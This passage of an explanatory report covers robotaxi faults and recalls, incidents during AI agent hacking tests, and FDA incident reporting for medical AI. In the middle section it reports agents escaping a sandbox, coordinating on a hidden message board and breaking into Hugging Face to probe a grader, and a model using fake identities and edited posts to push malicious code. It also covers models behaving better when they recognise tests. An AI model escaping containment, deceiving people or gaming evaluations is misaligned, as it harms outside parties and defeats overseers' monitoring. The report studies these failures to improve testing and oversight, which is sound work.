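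More driving was therefore an impractical way to find the fault, but an analysis on paper might have found it. Analysts using Leveson's method ask whether each action could be dangerous in some circumstances. An analyst who asked this about a car moving after a collision would have had a good chance of thinking of someone trapped underneath, because that can happen after many kinds of collision, even if few people would have imagined another car throwing a pedestrian into a robotaxi's lane. San Francisco's fire chief had objected to the expansion of robotaxi services that summer, but over a different danger, that the cars obstructed fire crews.

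Cruise's conduct the next day made matters much worse. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before staff met regulators. At the meetings, staff played a video of the accident but didn't point out the dragging, because they expected regulators to see it for themselves. Poor internet connections interrupted the video at some meetings. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

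On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation by the company. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permits to deploy cars and to test them without a human operator. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA over its crash reports and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

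Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had given regulators a full account of the collision on October 3, because the collision alone gave them reason to act. But regulators depended on Cruise for the video, the software's records and the explanation. Once they doubted Cruise's account of the crash, they had less reason to trust its reassurances about the rest of its driving.

### Waymo's expansion by stages

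Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has expanded to new places and new types of road. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later reached five cities (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). In November 2025, it began offering the public freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area (CyberGuy, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). A year later, it had 13 operating areas, five of which had freeway rides (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

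Software updates can spread faster than regulators approve new service. On January 28, 2026, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) for permission to carry passengers in more of the state and in a new vehicle, and the commission agreed on August 14. Waymo had broadly deployed the update that caused the school-bus fault within about four weeks of its release. The company may therefore expand cautiously into a new area while changing how every car in its existing areas drives.

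### The school-bus fault

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of what went wrong. The cars already had a feature to stop them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The August update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could determine that a car waiting behind or beside a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car would drive on while children were still getting on or off.

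Neither part was a fault on its own. The feature had caused no such trouble before, and the new prediction method was meant as an improvement. The case resembles Perrow's interacting failures, but it was easier to foresee than most of his examples, since one rule required the car to keep out of the bus's way and another required it to stay put.

Accumulating test miles would have been a poor way to find the school bus fault. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to it between September 25 and November 14, when its cars drove roughly 14 million miles. At that rate, about one citation per 1.2 million miles, a 100,000-mile test would have had only an 8% chance of producing one. Staging or simulating encounters with stopped school buses would be far more efficient, provided testers knew to test for them. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, the citation rate is one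 per 240 buses, and 720 encounters would give a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

Waymo dates the first known event to September 22, 2025, and says its own monitoring detected it. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus near children getting off, and a news report about it led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17. Because Waymo was driving two million miles a week, NHTSA considered it very likely that there had been other such incidents. There were no collisions. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and sent a correction to every affected car between November 5 and 17.

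The cars continued to pass school buses after the November correction. On January 12, 2026, one of them stopped for a bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, says that the assistant answered "No" and the car drove on. The November correction had been to the software, but this time a person made the mistake. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers did not set a high standard for comparison.

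On November 6, 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the correction. The period after the correction was much longer than the period before it, so this majority doesn't prove that the correction failed. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before completion and 30 in the next 35 school weeks, 60% would have happened afterwards, although the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.9. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. Even so, Waymo had presented the correction as a remedy, and a fall of that size would leave many children at risk.

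Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and violations lead to citations only when someone observes them.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had its first serious trouble on freeways about five months after it opened freeway rides to the public. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or prioritized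 avoiding other hazards.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on June 8 to issue a recall, which for robotaxis usually means a software update. The new software recognized construction zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on June 25.

Closed-lane incidents continued after the fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes two of the episodes that alarmed the state. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely.

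The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on November 11, calling its driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard". A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the incidents that led to the ban came after restrictions and corrective actions prompted by incidents in May. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes this as its second such halt of 2026.

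Even a summer without incidents would have been too short to show Waymo whether the fix was adequate. The 13 incidents in the first recall happened on only three days, because cars with the same software met the same closed lanes, so it is better to count days than cars. Three such days in about six months of public freeway service is one every two months. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about six months without another to be confident that the fix had reduced the rate at all. By October 1, it had been driving on freeways again for 14 weeks. If the fix had not changed the rate, there would still have been about a one in five chance of no incidents in that time.

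Waymo could evaluate the fix without waiting for failures, because closures that its cars handle correctly are also evidence. These presumably far outnumber the closures the cars enter. If Waymo had published the share of closures its cars handled correctly before and after June, outsiders could have judged the fix within weeks.

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. The first concerns closed freeway lanes and has no final remedy, so the cars are staying off freeways. The second concerns police officers directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, briefly lost sight of the officer when something blocked its view, and then had a collision. Waymo had finished updating its cars to address this problem on November 6. According to Rivers, both recalls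 cover Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 cars.

### Why the average is easier to predict than the next fault

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, through June of that year, and found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure depends on which human drivers count as comparable. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the operator has the detailed mileage data needed for such a comparison, and that the operator has an interest in the result.

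The figure is still strong evidence, partly because it has changed so little. In 2023, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared 7.14 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and estimated an 85% reduction in injury crashes. The driverless cars had been in only about three such crashes, so the estimate was very uncertain. But as a forecast it would have been nearly right three years later, after 38 times as many miles, several new cities and many software updates.

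By a rough calculation, the true reduction behind the newer figure of 82% would be between about 76% and 88%. At Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 208 injuries over 270 million miles. An 82% reduction leaves 37, and the range reflects chance variation in a count of that size. City streets have more crashes per mile than the national average, so the real counts are probably larger and the estimate more precise.

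The average can be this stable while new faults keep appearing. Imagine that a fleet's software has 1,000 different faults, each of which causes one incident per billion miles. In any 100 million miles, the fleet will have about 100 incidents, usually between 80 and 120, so an analyst could forecast the total confidently. But the first 100 million miles will reveal only about 95 of the 1,000 faults. If engineers fix none of them, about 90 of the next 100 incidents will come from faults that did not appear in those miles, so fixing all 95 would reduce the number of incidents by only about a tenth.

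Companies usually find the most common faults first, so early fixes tend to help more than they do in this example. The example also assumes that faults are independent. A single bad update reaches thousands of cars and could shift the average within days, so a stable record over 270 million miles is weaker evidence against a serious fault shared by many cars than it would be if faults were independent.

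Injury statistics also omit dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. The 11 freeway incidents in October and November caused no collisions, so they add nothing to an injury count, although people were working in some of the closed lanes. A fault that caused one injury every 50 million miles would add about five injuries to the 37 in the rough calculation and lower the overall reduction from 82% to 80%, a change few people would notice.

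Waymo and the DMV can therefore both be right. Waymo's analysis covers all its driving, most of which took place long before the autumn's incidents. The DMV had to decide about the danger to construction workers on freeways, where Waymo's public service was only a year old. A low average risk does little for those workers if the remaining danger falls mainly on them.

### What companies have to report

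NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance, the most serious within five days and less serious ones monthly. After a Waymo car hit a child near a California school on January 23, 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on January 28.

Lin and colleagues explain why the resulting data cannot show which company is safest. First reports may be incomplete or unverified, and several reports may describe the same crash. Companies also differ in how much they can learn about a crash, so one that monitors its cars closely may appear to have more crashes. Above all, the reports do not include exposure, such as miles driven. Medical incident reports have the same gap.

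California used to collect a different measure, the number of times a test car's automation disengaged, along with the miles driven. Lin and colleagues note that companies chose their own routes and conditions, so a low disengagement rate might only mean that the roads were easy. The state has since adopted broader safety reporting.

The federal order is also limited to crashes, so an operator does not have to report an incident in which a robotaxi passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything. In December 2025, NHTSA had to request details and video of school-bus incidents that were not reportable under the order (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked for the missing exposure data, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

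The table shows how the main faults came to light.

| Fault | Who or what revealed it | Did a crash report reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Cruise car dragging a pedestrian** | Cruise knew within hours, and regulators learned the full story later | No, Cruise's report left out the dragging |
| **Waymo passing school buses** | Waymo's monitoring, a news report and cameras on buses | No, there was no crash |
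| **Remote assistant's wrong answer** | Austin's school district, then federal investigators | No, there was no crash |
| **Waymo in closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026** | Not stated for most incidents, though a public video showed a related one | No, there was no crash |
| **Waymo and the obstructed police officer** | A collision | Possibly |

Outsiders were most useful where they had their own measurements. Good Morning America reports that cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the incidents there, and the school district had counted at least 19 since August 2025. That is more than the 12 citations Waymo listed for the whole country, although some of the 19 may have had other causes. In a November email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) cited the district's letter and asked Waymo whether it would stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped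 off, as the district had requested. Austin's large share of the known incidents may be partly due to its bus cameras, which few towns have.

Regulators found few of the faults themselves. They were more useful afterwards, when NHTSA checked whether the school-bus correction had worked and California took the cars off its freeways. To act earlier, they would need regular figures, broken down by software version, on how often the cars encounter school buses, construction zones and police officers, and how often they respond correctly. Waymo could probably supply much of this from its own records, but the crash-reporting order does not require it.

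## AI agents that caused harm during testing

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes many steps on its own to complete a task. If those tools reach the outside world, testing the agent can do harm. A language model that only answers questions does not pose this danger, because its answers have no effect until somebody uses them. Robotaxis pose a similar danger, since they can hurt someone during a test drive, so California makes companies begin with a safety driver on board. Two tests of AI agents' hacking ability caused harm in July 2026, one run by OpenAI and the other by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

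Both organizations had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Developers normally add filters that block dangerous activity, but these filters make it hard to measure how well an agent could hack without them. Evaluators therefore remove the filters and run the agent in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to isolate it from other systems.

### OpenAI's test and the break-in at Hugging Face

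OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but let them install software through a shared internal service. Agents used that service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

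OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

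OpenAI's first statement described the break-in as a search for secret information that would help the agents cheat. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' written reasoning that most attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated grader worked, rather than for the answers. These agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but expected the grader to reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

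Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to its own agents, which it linked to the break-in on July 20, nine days after the attack began.

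### The warnings before the break-in

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour for weeks. The table draws on OpenAI's own timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
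| **June 27** | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| **July 4 to 6** | The agents' activity crashed the shared service | OpenAI closed the known openings and rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
| **July 7 and 8** | OpenAI restarted the tests, and agents built a new board within about a day | None |
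| **July 11 to 13** | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| **July 19** | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research network | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests |

These warnings are good evidence of foresight, because staff recorded them before the break-in and they concerned the behaviour that led to it. The choice of target also had a precedent, since an agent in a May training run had used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to judge how reasonable the advice of June 27 looked at the time. But the July outage gave OpenAI a second reason to find out what the agents were doing, and the company restarted the tests within three days.

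OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have led to a faster response. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* describes the pause that followed. OpenAI also built stronger sandboxes and began requiring automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever those models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

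### Could tests of single agents have predicted the group?

Tests of single agents could have revealed some of the behaviors that contributed to the harm, including cheating, which OpenAI already knew was common, and persistence on tasks that have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An evaluator could give one agent an impossible task and see whether it stops or looks for a way around the rules.

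The group did things that a lone agent could not. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others, which an agent working alone would have no reason to do. Agents also took instructions from one another. OpenAI describes one agent that reasoned it should not do unauthorized harm to Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. This is a clear case of emergence, and testing the same agents one at a time would not have revealed it.

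The number of agents also mattered, as scale does for rare faults in robotaxis. If only one agent in 10,000 would find a way onto the internet by itself, a test of 100 separate agents would almost certainly miss the problem, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands. Once agents can exchange messages, one that finds a way can share it with all the others.

A test in which many agents share a service would have given a better forecast, and OpenAI had in effect been running one by accident since May. Agents had cooperated, reached the internet and taken over the shared service before any of them entered Hugging Face. Knowing this, OpenAI still could not have predicted which company the agents would attack or how many would take part, but it would have had enough reason to expect trouble outside the sandbox. Even so, one of the three outside investigators later wrote a personal essay titled *The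 Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

### The AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5

AISI, a British government body, tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities. In late July it ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The challenge used a simulated network, but AISI gave the agents real internet access so they could download tools. AISI did not expect them to use that access against real people.

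AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

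On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They shut down every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody was watching the test as it ran.

The published counts imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave again, partly because the runs were not independent, as some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible without going outside the permitted limits. That mistake only partly explains the behavior, since agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

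AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. The programmer Simon Willison replied that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" with open internet access and the filters off. Willison had the benefit of hindsight, but AISI already used tighter network controls in all its other tests. It admits that it had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. It now requires a justification for any internet access and is adding live monitoring, as well as checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

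### What the model said and what it did

AISI later replayed the scenario to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. Anthropic's own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published the same month, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

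An evaluator who had only questioned Mythos 5 about right and wrong would therefore have made a bad forecast. The replays do not fully explain why the model's actions differed from its answers. It may have judged the attack harmful and continued in order to complete the task, or it may have treated the statement that the person was real as part of a fictional exercise. AISI's first report described the evidence on this point as mixed. The distinction made no difference to the maintainer, but it matters a great deal for forecasting. A model that attacks because it thinks everything is a game might behave better in ordinary use, but one that sets aside its own judgement under pressure would not.

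Anthropic found four other incidents in which the confusion was the evaluators' fault. They had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

### When a model recognizes a test

Recognition can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model does something harmful in a share *r* of real cases, recognizes a share *q* of tests, and always behaves well when it does. Then

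harmful rate in tests = *r* × (1 − *q*)

If *r* is 1% and *q* is 90%, the tests will show a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

This makes it hard to tell whether a new model is an improvement. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said that they were being tested. If attacks fell from 20% to 5%, for example, the new model could be four times as safe, or it could be just as dangerous but hold back in the three-quarters of tests it recognizes. Counting how often a model says it is being tested gives some idea of *q*, but a model might recognize a test without saying so.

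The obvious remedy is to make tests look like real use. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describes a test set-up that does this. None of the tested models could reliably tell its records from those of real deployment. This is encouraging, but Souly still lists models' ability to recognize tests as a limitation, and a later model may spot differences that these models missed.

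### Three limits of testing before release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between results in tests and behaviour in use. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which gives three reasons for the gap.

Many tests do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. A model may find a shortcut to the right answer in a multiple-choice test, or perform worse in a test than it can elsewhere. ExploitGym had this weakness because an agent could have earned full marks by working out the flag without exploiting the specified flaw.

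Even a test that measures the right ability may not predict behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to sound warm made errors such as endorsing false beliefs 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, despite similar benchmark scores. A test can also overstate the risk in use. OpenAI found after the break-in that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. The July test therefore poorly predicted what ChatGPT would do for customers, though it directly showed what the same models did inside OpenAI without those protections.

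The last reason is that testers cannot think of every way a system might fail. Researchers have got past models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Testers can test for that trick once somebody has found it, just as they can now test for agents that build message boards.

### Isolation, realism and outside assessors

The main objection to this pessimism is that better testing would have prevented or revealed much of what happened. This argument is strong for AISI's incident, because an agent without open internet access could not have contacted the maintainer. It is weaker for OpenAI's, because OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and failed when they found previously unknown flaws in the shared service. OpenAI has since removed that service, but there may be other ways out of isolation.

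Isolating an agent also makes a test less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. An agent without it may behave differently or work out that it is being tested. Testers could instead build a convincing imitation of the internet, with simulated people for the agent to deceive, but this takes a lot of work and capable models may recognize it as fake.

Monitoring avoids this conflict because it leaves the agent's surroundings unchanged. OpenAI calculates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The company had improved its monitoring tools with knowledge of the incident, so this was an easier test than a live one. An alarm also achieves little if the people who receive it decide to let the run continue, as happened after the June 27 alert.

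Outside assessors could help by asking questions that a company's own staff do not. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's argument that independent researchers should investigate such incidents with deep access, which could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited them to seven questions, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and it could redact their report. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had were too long to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them, but their work still corrected the account of the agents' motive.

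Both companies have since agreed to more lasting arrangements. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who will work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These agreements are voluntary and separate from any legal duty to report serious incidents.

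It is uncertain whether an embedded assessor would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. AISI is an outside assessor, and its own test went wrong. At OpenAI, an internal team had seen the message board in May, and on-call staff had traced it to ExploitGym in June. An assessor who also noticed it would have helped only by persuading someone with authority over the tests to stop them.

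## Incident reports and recalls for medical AI

The outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic work under voluntary agreements, but medical device manufacturers have been legally required for decades to report serious malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and they recall faulty devices. The same rules apply to AI devices, so their record shows how well an established monitoring system finds faults that approval missed. The system does find faults, some within months, but it was developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants and is poorly suited to detecting that a model has become less accurate.

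### How the FDA clears a device and hears about its faults

Nearly all AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is similar enough to one already on sale, its "predicate". Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, point out that this route does not require prospective testing on people, and that many AI devices therefore go on sale with little or no clinical evaluation.

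Similarity to another product is weaker evidence of performance for a model than for a piece of hardware. Two programs can have the same purpose but learn from different patients' records and fail on different patients. Clearing one because it resembles the other assumes that a good result for one product predicts a good result for another, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX-8.

Evidence of how AI medical devices affect patients' health is rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Three devices had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed some trials, but it would have to have missed hundreds of devices for such evidence to be common.

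A device can also change after the FDA clears it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers can agree on certain future changes with the FDA in advance and then make them without a new submission. This lets a company improve a model quickly, but makes monitoring after release more important.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reporting rules. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause them if they happened again. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, and doctors can report voluntarily. The FDA collects the reports in a public database called MAUDE. If a device is faulty, the manufacturer usually starts a recall itself. A recall does not always take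 the device out of use, because the manufacturer may be able to repair or update it.

### What recalls show about approval

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) were involved in 182 recalls. A recall that covered several devices was counted once for each device. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards.

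Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share reported for all 510(k) devices. Many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall, which could inflate this share. Lee and colleagues also estimated the share of devices that stay free of recalls, which allows for this, and found it was 96.6% after one year and 91.8% after five. The risk of a first recall was therefore 3.4% in the first year and averaged about 1.2 percentage points in each of the next four. Since ordinary use exposed some faults within a year, a longer trial in ordinary use might have caught them before wide release.

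Finding a fault did not always lead to a quick repair. When the study ended, 108 of the recalls were unresolved, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers. A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It covered 903 devices up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days.

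| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| **With a clinical performance study** | 505 | 2.6% |
| **Without one** | 218 | 7.8% |
| **No information about one** | 180 | 7.2% |
| **Software only** | 664 | 2.1% |
| **Software combined with hardware** | 239 | 12.1% |

The raw rates look similar to the earlier result, but after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, devices with no information about a study had only 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with that information. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. They still describe the risk as higher because they required only an 80% probability that it was higher.

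Hardware had a larger effect, raising the risk of recall about 4.5 times. Some of these recalls may have been for problems with a scanner's wiring rather than its AI. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware. If devices with hardware were also less likely to have a clinical study, this could explain part of their stronger result.

Neither study adjusted for how much doctors used each device. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the 2025 study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. A simpler possibility is that their products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault. Better testing before clearance would probably prevent some recalls, but these studies cannot show how many.

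Ren and colleagues also tested incident reporting directly, if roughly, by searching MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Only 14 had a matching report in MAUDE, and the published figures do not show whether those reports came before the recall. They matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they probably missed some. Even so, incident reports cannot have been the first visible sign of trouble for many of these devices. Manufacturers may have found the faults through their own testing or complaints that never became public reports.

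### What the malfunction reports contain

Babic and colleagues examined 943 MAUDE reports, covering 823 AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2023. The reports are heavily concentrated in a few types of device. A laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor sold directly to consumers (275) together account for 63%, and the four most-reported types account for 776 reports, or 82%. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this can't be right if their table of device types is correct, because four devices can belong to at most four types and so can account for at most 82%.

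Most of the laboratory reports were about misidentified microbes. Misidentification can be dangerous, but the reports seldom make clear how serious the mistake was or whether the AI caused it. Some of the glucose reports describe user errors, such as using expired test strips. Both deaths in the data involved glucose monitor users, and neither report indicated that the device was to blame.

Many reports also lack basic facts.

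| Missing from the report | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the event happened** | 100% | 90% |
| **Whether a health professional reported it** | 73% | 43% |
| **When it happened** | 32% | 22% |
| **The reporter's occupation** | 30% | 13% |

How well medical AI works can depend heavily on where it is used. Epic's first sepsis model worked much better at some hospitals than at others, and no one could detect such a difference from incident reports that omit location.

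Better-completed forms would still miss many AI faults, because each report describes one event and these faults appear only across a group of patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can call that a malfunction, since an 80% estimate leaves a 20% chance of it. But if the device gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, even though no single patient's case would have justified a report.

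MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports for medical devices, has no category for a model that works worse for one ethnic group or gives very different answers for two similar patients. It also has no category for drift, a distribution shift that develops during use. The patients may change (covariate shift), or the same test results may come to imply a different risk (concept drift).

Some failures produce no report because nothing dramatic happens. Staff who find a sepsis tool useless may ignore its alerts, for example, and neither they nor the manufacturer would normally consider that a reportable event.

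### Why a count is neither a rate nor proof of safety

The number of reports a device generates depends on three things:

expected reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

A hospital wants to know the harm rate, but the database contains only the result on the left. The table uses two invented devices to show how misleading a comparison of counts can be.

| | Device A | Device B |
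|---|---|---|
| **Uses** | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| **Harms per 10,000 uses** | 1 | 10 |
| **Harms** | 100 | 100 |
| **Share reported** | 50% | 5% |
| **Reports** | 50 | 5 |

One device could be ten times as dangerous per use as another but have a tenth as many reports. Babic and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers of the two most-reported products may just be unusually diligent about reporting. A system that monitors patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right person.

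A lack of incident reports is weak evidence that a device is safe. If each harm has a 5% chance of being reported, a device must cause 59 harms before the chance of at least one report reaches 95%.

Researchers can estimate how many adverse drug reactions go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review, drew on studies that compared the reactions in official reports with those found by intensive data collection. If researchers find 200 reactions in patients' records and only 10 were reported, 95% went unreported. The same method could work for AI devices, but reviewers would find it harder to recognize the harm. A rash that appears after a patient starts a new drug suggests a cause, whereas a cancer that an AI system missed looks like the natural course of the disease unless someone goes back to the original scan.

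### Medicines and the time it takes to find harm

New medicines usually undergo trials on patients before approval, yet regulators often discover serious risks later. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review, cites research showing that about a third of new treatments approved between 2001 and 2010 later required significant safety action. The FDA most often added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. The review also cites an earlier study in which half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

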